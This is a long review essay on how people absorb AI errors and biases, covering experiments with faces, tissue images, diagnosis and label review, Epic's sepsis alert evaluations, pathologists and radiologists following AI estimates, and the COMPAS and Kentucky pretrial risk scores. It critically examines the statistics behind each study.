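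Participants also rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one highest and gave the biased and noisy ones similar ratings. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, because by their calculations it had influenced people as much as the accurate one. These calculations are shaky because they compare a change in bias with a change in accuracy, which have no natural common scale. One version also divides the change in bias by the person's original bias, which was close to zero on average, so the results could be very unstable. A safer conclusion is that people did not notice the biased algorithm influencing them more than the noisy one, even though only the biased one had pushed their estimates in a consistent direction.

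The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Fifty people looked at six faces of different races and genders and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before viewing the generated images and 100 times after. They picked the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A comparison group of 50 people, who saw abstract patterns instead, picked the white man 28% of the time before and 27% after.

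This change was less clearly an error. Glickman and Sharot cite figures in which men hold 44% of US financial manager jobs, and white men must hold fewer, so 38% is not obviously further from reality than 32%. The researchers had also told participants that they were looking at AI-generated financial managers, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they thought the task was about. The experiment does show that passive viewing for a few seconds at a time can shift judgements, without any advice on a particular case.

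### How much of the loop was closed

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their face experiment passed a bias from people to a network and from the network to new people, but they did not train a second network on the new people's answers. A second network might well have been more biased than the first, since 61% of those answers from the last block were "more sad". But nobody measured this, and the bias could not have grown beyond 50 points, when every answer would be "more sad".

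People may also lose some of the learned bias between rounds. The 50 people who later worked with the network started with a slight bias of their own, answering "more sad" for 52% of the first arrays, and lost it while practising alone. If the learned bias faded in the same way, it would mostly be gone by the time people produced the next set of labels, unless the network was always in use. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. Their participants were also members of the public judging unfamiliar pictures, whereas experts such as pathologists have years of experience to weigh against a model's answers.

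### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what people do after an AI system is switched off. Participants played clinicians detecting an invented disease from tissue images. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark and some light. Half the participants were told that a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and the other half were told it meant the patient did not.

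The "AI" was a script that labelled each image as positive or negative. It was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Anyone who looked carefully could see these errors, and people without the AI misclassified only about 6% of the affected images. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels got an average of 2.2 of the ten affected images wrong, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone.

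In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online then classified 25 more images without AI. The AI's users had misclassified 35% of the affected images while it was on, and they still misclassified 18% after it was off, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. Five of the new images had exactly as many dark cells as light ones, so they had no correct answer under the rule. Former AI users classified these in the direction of the AI's bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for the others. They had apparently extended the AI's error to a kind of image it had never labelled.

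In the third experiment, practising without the AI first did not protect people from repeating its errors. Participants who began alone misclassified 7% of the affected images, then 37% once the AI was turned on, the same rate as people who had it from the start. Those who started with the AI still misclassified 33% after it was turned off, a drop that was not statistically significant. Overall, 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, so noticing an AI's mistakes does not necessarily stop people from repeating them.

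Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped examining the images while the AI was on and needed time to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The third experiment supports the second explanation, because the error rate hardly fell when the AI was switched off. People's answers to the ambiguous images also support it, because inattention alone would not push answers towards the AI's bias.

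These results are harder to defend as sensible deference than those of the face experiment, because people had a clear rule and could apply it well. The unaided phase directly followed the assisted one, so the experiments show only that the influence lasts for the rest of a short session, although Vicente and Matute describe it as long-term.

### Learning from a distrusted model

People can also absorb a bias from a model whose advice they mostly reject. This seems to have happened in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), in which 46 people in Britain diagnosed invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants judged each patient from ten symptoms, then saw a model's diagnosis and could change their answer. The researchers had told them that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe, so ignoring this would be base-rate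 neglect.

Everyone used two models for 60 patients each. One had learned from equal numbers of patients with each disease. The other had learned from data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue, as might happen with records from an outbreak. The researchers chose cases for which each model gave correct advice exactly half the time, so a difference in visible accuracy could not explain the results.

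Participants were wary of the skewed model. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. They were also better at rejecting its wrong advice, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced model. Even so, the skewed model's advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the balanced model's advice, which reduced those odds by about a fifth.

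With the skewed model, people also became more likely to choose dengue as the session went on, even before they saw the model's advice on each patient. With the balanced model, they chose dengue less often over time. This resembles the results with the faces and dots, but it needs a new test because the sample was small and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plans.

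Von Felten and colleagues call the result a "compound human–AI bias", in which a person's base-rate neglect and a model's skewed data reinforce each other. How much participants neglected base rates before receiving advice depends on the standard used. The researchers defined neglect as choosing two diseases equally often, and by that standard participants did fairly well with dengue. But they still chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, which is a lot for a disease they had just heard was very rare. The researchers also acknowledge that anchoring could explain part of the result.

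### Reviewed labels as training data

In the experiments with faces and tissue, people formed their own answers under an AI's influence. In many companies, workers instead review labels that a model has already suggested, and developers use the reviewed labels to train the next model. This feedback loop is more direct because any wrong suggestion a reviewer accepts enters the training data.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw ten tables from the reports, each with a suggested figure, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

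Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. The extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Requiring corrections could still be a bad choice if missed errors are the main worry, as they would be when the labels train another model.

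A week before the experiment, Beck and colleagues asked some of the participants about their attitudes towards AI. People more favourable to AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor a run of three wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and the researchers suspect people were already doing their best.

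Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A model trained on the reviewed labels would therefore learn from data in which people had caught most of the obvious mistakes but missed most of the subtle ones. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

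### Scores that change the people they describe

The person a score describes sometimes sees it too, and their reaction can make a wrong score come true. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people who played borrowers in a game. An investor could keep ten units of money or send them to the borrower, who would receive 30. The borrower could then repay any amount, including nothing.

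A model used questionnaire answers to predict whether each borrower would repay more than ten units, which would leave the investor better off. Before learning the model's actual prediction, borrowers said how much they would repay under each possible prediction. Bauer and Gill could therefore see how the same person responded to a correct and an incorrect prediction.

Borrowers who received no prediction repaid an average of 12.2 units. Those who knew that the investor had seen the prediction repaid 13.5 units if it was favourable and 9.1 if it was unfavourable. The effect came mainly from wrong predictions, and correct ones had no significant effect. Compared with similar people who received no prediction, people whom the researchers classed as naturally fair repaid 31% less when the model had predicted they would be selfish, and people classed as selfish repaid 32% more when it had predicted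 they would be fair.

The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because nobody can observe a borrower's true nature. Bauer and Gill classified people by their answers to a survey question about returning favours, and in the group without predictions this classification matched people's behaviour only 63% of the time. Asking everyone to respond to both predictions may also have drawn attention to the contrast between them.

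Bauer and Gill suggest two reasons for the effect. First, borrowers may have anchored on the score, using it as a starting point for judging how much they ought to repay. They adjusted their repayments towards the score even when they knew that the investor had not seen it. Second, when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and sent the money anyway, borrowers may have used the investor's apparent indifference as an excuse to repay less. These borrowers thought the investor expected only 5.8 units back, compared with 12.6 among borrowers without a prediction.

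An investor who ignored an unfavourable prediction was repaid less because the borrower knew about it, which made the prediction look more accurate than it was. Retraining a model on these repayments would partly reinforce its mistakes, even if the records were complete and nobody had used the score to decide where to look. Bauer and Gill report that the additional effect of an override occurred only when the score came from an algorithm, not from human experts.

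### Warnings and explanations

If people can learn a model's bias, an obvious remedy is to warn them about it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tried this in three experiments with the same kind of tissue images as before. The AI was wrong about one type of image, which made up a sixth of the total. The table shows how often people misclassified that type:

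| Experiment and information given | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: none | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: none | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the period when the AI was on. The group that read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either of the others. After the AI was turned off, none of the groups differed significantly. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, which may be wise, but this experiment does not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

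The students who received no accuracy figure later estimated that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the truth than the other two groups' estimates. They still made the most errors. Skitka's students also checked their automated aid less carefully than their beliefs about it would suggest. They underestimated the aid but still followed its wrong instructions.

In the second experiment, some of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and they made significantly fewer errors overall than those who did not read it. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made far more errors than people who classified the images without it, and the warning did not significantly change that gap.

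After the AI was turned off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. Warned users did not differ significantly from people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from inheriting the bias. However, warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other, so the case for a lasting benefit rests mainly on the second experiment. In the first two experiments, warnings also did not significantly affect how people classified the ambiguous images.

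A warning had little downside in this task because people could do the task almost perfectly without help. It could do more harm where a model performs better than the people using it. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. The participants who distrusted the skewed dengue model also ignored most of the correct advice that could have helped them.

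Another common proposal is to explain how a model reached its output, but the evidence for this is mixed, and some studies have found that explanations make people rely on a model even more. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that better training data may matter more. They did not compare the two approaches, but people were more than four times as likely to accept useful corrections from their balanced model as from the skewed one.

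## Tumour estimates and sepsis alerts in hospitals

The volunteers who judged faces and tissue images took on a model's errors. In a hospital, doctors can also influence the model, because many medical models use the patient's record, and much of that record consists of what doctors have done. Suppose a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders antibiotics. If the model treats an antibiotic order as a sign of infection, its score goes up, and the doctor sees a warning that appears to confirm her judgement. She may take the warning for a second opinion even though it largely reflects her own.

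### A sepsis score that follows the doctor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. One of the most common warning systems comes from Epic Systems, whose medical-record software serves 54% of American patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic released the first version in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

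The training labels depended on doctors too. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers defined sepsis onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the score worked before doctors acted. They used data from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis by standard official criteria. For each stay, they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can indicate that a doctor suspects sepsis. They then evaluated the model three times, each time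 excluding more of its later predictions.

The main measure was the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The other columns use the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
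|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage gave doctors no information.

Ordinary validation misses this problem because it measures warning time up to the moment the patient meets the official criteria. In 85% of the septic stays, doctors had already placed at least one of the four orders by then. Suppose a patient's score is 3 at 9:00. At 10:00, a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. By 10:20 the score is 8, and at 11:00 the patient meets the criteria. An ordinary test would record 40 minutes of warning, even though the doctor acted 20 minutes before the score reached 8.

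The usual test also uses only the highest score from each stay. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, so the septic patients had about three times as many chances of a high score. Stopping at the first order may have the opposite effect, because half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while some other patients probably went for days without any such order. This could explain why the last figure was slightly worse than chance.

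It is less certain that the model did badly because it had relied on doctors' orders. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic information and past visits but no doctors' orders. The comparison model's AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model, and there is less data to use. The AUROC fell by 0.15 for the Epic model and 0.09 for the comparison model, so roughly three-fifths of the Epic model's loss might have occurred even if it had ignored doctors' orders. This is a rough estimate because the two models differ in other ways. There is strong evidence that the score gave no useful early warning at this hospital, but weaker evidence that doctors' suspicion accounted for most of its apparent skill.

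Some details do fit the copying explanation. The AUROC was 0.61 for predictions made before a fluid order but only 0.53 for those made before a blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis. In two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis.

Epic's spokesperson told Becker's, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. This does not contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that adds no information could still help by reminding a busy doctor to act or by bringing in a colleague. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

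Epic had objected to an earlier Michigan study on different grounds. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company said the researchers had set the alert threshold low, which would produce more false alarms. But the hospital's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and the AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

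### The second version and its labels

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site.

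Epic made this large improvement without removing doctors' actions from the inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the data that the second version uses. A model can therefore use such inputs without depending on them for most of its accuracy.

The new figures are still based on each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version by this method, but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.72 and 0.83. These lower figures are closer to the performance a doctor should expect from a single score. False alarms were also common, and hospitals would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find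 one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

The definition of sepsis creates a problem that is harder to fix. Under the criteria that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis if an organ begins to fail around the time of a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected only if someone has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody treats therefore counts as not having sepsis. Conversely, if a patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason and an alert prompts a cautious doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the doctor's response may make the patient meet the definition, and the alert will count as correct.

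Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that recorded sepsis was no more common after the second version was introduced than before. However, all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version, so the comparison shows only that changing models did not increase recorded cases. The sites also tuned the second version on their own past records. If these included years when the first version was in use, the second was trained partly on diagnoses that the first version's alerts had helped to produce. Nobody has measured how many such diagnoses there were.

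### Pathologists with an AI estimate

The readers in *Stuck on Suggestions* were practising experts, unlike the students who sorted invented tissue images. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI was a real cell detector, highly accurate on about half of the images but substantially wrong on the rest.

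Laboratories need this percentage to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. To count harmful reversals, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA sequencing, and treated an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 made a correct estimate wrong.

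The 38 harmful reversals are 7% of all the estimates. By this measure, the AI spoiled slightly more judgements than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error. This is possible because a small shift near 25% can change the outcome of a case, while a large improvement elsewhere does not. An expert can make this mistake only when the first judgement was right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher than 7%. But some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, since a person who estimates 23% one day might estimate 27% two weeks later. The experts never did a second round without the AI, so nobody knows how many.

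### Splitting an estimate into its sources

Rosbach and colleagues then used a regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the experts' final estimates from their first estimates and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

The model also includes an adjustment for each person, since some people give higher estimates than others. If two experts give the same first estimate but the AI's estimate is ten points higher for one of them, that expert's final estimate should be about 4.4 points higher. An expert who starts at 20% and sees an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, before adding the constant, which is enough to cross the 25% line. An expert can therefore make a harmful reversal without fully adopting the AI's answer.

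The coefficient of 0.44 works like the weight on advice and is in the usual range. Rosbach and colleagues mention a study in which general practitioners gave an algorithm's cancer-risk estimates an average weight of 0.54. The researchers interpret their own result as moderate anchoring. But advice from an equally accurate source should get a weight of about 0.5, so a weight of 0.44 does not by itself show that the experts relied too much on the AI.

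The coefficient probably also overstates the AI's influence. The experts looked at each image again in the second round, which gave them new evidence about the true percentage. Because the AI's estimate also contains evidence about that percentage, the experts' second estimates would tend to agree with it even if they had ignored the AI. Assigning the AI's estimates at random, as in the South Korean pension experiment, would avoid this problem.

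The same difficulty affects an otherwise encouraging result. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised good advice, but looking at the image again would also have moved them closer to the AI whenever it was right.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

With a ten-second limit, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and that of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes anchoring stronger, but the experts' extra reliance on the AI may have been sensible, because time pressure also made their own judgement worse. Their unaided errors were about 13% larger with the limit, so the variance of those errors was about 27% larger. By the formula for the best weight on advice, an expert who rightly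 gave the AI a weight of 0.41 without a limit should give it about 0.47 with one.

There were 19 harmful reversals with the time limit and 19 without it. In these cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. A countdown for each image is also artificial, since the time pressure on pathologists usually comes from having many samples to get through.

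More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a measure much like the weight on advice, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 from the lowest level (less than five years) to the highest (more than 15). Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years of experience. Experience may make people less likely to follow bad advice but also slower to accept good advice.

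People who were more confident in their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their final estimate relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI could increase reliance on it. But people reported their confidence after giving the estimate, so moving closer to the AI's figure could equally have made them feel reassured.

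### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

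| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped here too, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The contrast with the pathologists' 7% is smaller than it looks, because the 7% is a share of all cases. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. If the radiologists would otherwise have done as well on these as on the rest, the wrong suggestions caused errors in 11% of all the later ratings by very experienced readers and 18% of those by inexperienced ones. These are probably upper limits, since correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column above what the radiologists could achieve alone.

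The researchers had also given the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions, much as Rastogi and colleagues had done with their misleading accuracy figure. The experiment shows how far a radiologist can follow a system that has been right until then, but not how often a real product would mislead one.

### Faulty advice from language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis in prose, often with reasons. In a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had first taken a course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*

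The doctors who received some faulty advice had an average accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to a newsletter by the physician Bhargav Patel. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower. Training did not fully protect the doctors from faulty advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group. The trial also can't show whether doctors would have done better without AI advice, because both groups had access to it.

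Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did include a group without AI, and they left the model's own errors in place instead of inventing some. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three forms:

| Form of advice | Accuracy compared with working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
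|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. For the ranked list, the figures refer to its first entry.

The result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors consider several possible diagnoses partly to avoid fixing on the first one. They gave the model's wrong first choice more often with the list than with either of the other forms. However, the model's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, compared with five with the plain diagnosis and four with the reasoning. Some of those extra cases may have been ones that radiologists also find hard, so matching the model's wrong diagnosis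 doesn't prove that a doctor followed it.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. There is little support for this in the table, since doctors agreed with the model's wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning may instead have persuaded them to accept correct advice more often. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. The step-by-step form still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they included only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. They note that this also removed the cases where the advice had made the most difference.

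Doctors can also benefit too little from a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

### The cost of disagreeing

A doctor who doubts an AI's advice may still follow it for fear of a lawsuit. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study that Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In the case, a radiologist found no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

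AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on two groups of jurors. The first group read that a radiologist had looked at a scan once, after the AI flagged it, and 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The second group read that the radiologist had looked at the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, reaching the same conclusion each time, and 74 of 140 jurors (52.9%) found a failure of care. The gap is about 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

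The second figure was close to what the researchers had found in scenarios without any AI. An initial reading without the AI may remove the extra blame for disagreeing with it. But the radiologist in that scenario also looked twice, and jurors may have been giving credit for the extra effort. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice after the flag, would have separated the two explanations. The jurors also decided alone and online, without lawyers or discussion with other jurors.

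In the team's earlier experiments, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, and more sympathetic when they knew how often the AI made mistakes. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the risk of disagreeing gives radiologists a reason to go along with the AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a similar pattern for treatment decisions. Their participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, with or against an AI's recommendation. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Grouping the average ratings by the dose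 the patient received shows what the AI's support was worth:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group gave a higher rating when the AI had agreed with the doctor. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Two of the six differences, for German doctors judging the standard dose and German adults judging the non-standard one, could be due to chance. The result for German doctors matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

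These studies show that doctors have an incentive to agree with the AI to protect themselves, at least when the patient has come to harm, but none observed doctors changing a decision for this reason. If doctors do respond to the incentive, hospital records will contain more diagnoses and treatments that agree with the AI, whether or not the doctors were convinced. Reading a scan first without the AI would take more of a radiologist's time, but it could also help with this problem. If hospitals stored these first readings separately, developers could train or test the next model on judgements made before anyone had seen the AI's answer for that scan. These readings might still carry any bias that the radiologist had learned from earlier cases.

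## Reoffending scores and the judges who see them

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home or must first pay bail, which keeps those who can't afford it in jail. The hearing often takes about five minutes, and many courts give the judge a risk score. Judges can face public blame for disagreeing with a score, much as doctors can face a lawsuit. Judges also control which outcomes enter the records, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the city.

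### What the scores predict

Pretrial scores estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Recidivism scores cover a longer period, often two years, and courts also use them for sentencing and parole. The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates defendants on a scale up to 10.

Some of these tools are simple checklists. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the checklist Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. It gave a defendant seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, and two points each for a missed court date, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range. An earlier felony conviction added one point, which made the same person "high risk". Judges heard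 only the risk level, not the points used to calculate it.

More than half of those 13 points come from the pending case, which usually began with an arrest. An arrest that one score was meant to predict can therefore raise the same person's next score.

Being arrested again is also different from committing another crime. Police never solve some crimes, and they arrest some innocent people. Patrols partly determine who gets caught, as the crime forecasts showed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 released defendants in each of two districts commit a new crime, and that police catch half of them in the east and a quarter in the west. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model could predict rearrest well and still make eastern defendants look twice as dangerous as western ones, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

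Outcomes are also missing for everyone judges kept in jail. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only after a lenient decision, because nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. If judges nearly always jail people with a certain trait, a model can learn about that trait only from the few they released, who may have been unusual. Releasing more people would give the next model better data.

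### Scores that moved ratings but not accuracy

Two online experiments tested how COMPAS scores affect members of the public. In the first, 225 American workers read short profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They rated each person's risk and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, and their predictions were right 54.2% of the time. A second group also saw the COMPAS scores and was right 51.0% of the time. A third group saw the scores with a warning, based on wording from Wisconsin's Supreme Court, that COMPAS might rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often. This group was right 53.5% of the time. The differences between the three groups could all be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right 65.0% of the time.

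In the second experiment, the researchers lowered every score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, as far as the scale allowed. The two groups rated the same defendants, and their average risk ratings were 3.88 and 5.96. The scores they saw were at most six points apart, so at least 35% of the difference carried over into the ratings. The researchers also calculated this percentage separately for each defendant and got an average of 57%.

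The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things and made different comparisons. Someone who raises a risk rating from 3 to 4 will probably still predict "no new crime", so ratings can change a lot while few predictions do. The first experiment compared a real score with no score, and a real score has little visible effect if it is close to what people already think. The second pushed two groups in opposite directions, which makes any influence much easier to see.

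It is still surprising that the real scores didn't help. If the workers had adopted COMPAS's answer in a random half of the cases where they disagreed with it, their accuracy should have risen by about five points, but the first experiment was large enough that its results make a gain of more than about one point unlikely. The workers may have followed the score mainly when it made little difference, or overruled it in the wrong cases.

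The researchers describe the second result as anchoring bias. But COMPAS was more accurate than the workers, who could not have known that someone had altered the scores, so giving the scores a weight of one half or more might have been reasonable.

### Using a tool without knowing how good it is

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran a larger experiment with a risk tool of their own. They trained it on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, of whom 29.8% were arrested again or missed a court date. They then asked 1,156 people to estimate this risk for 40 defendants each. Another 732 people estimated whether borrowers would repay their loans, using a second tool. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better:

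| What people saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| The tool's estimate | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| The tool's estimate, after giving their own | 0.218 | 0.187 |
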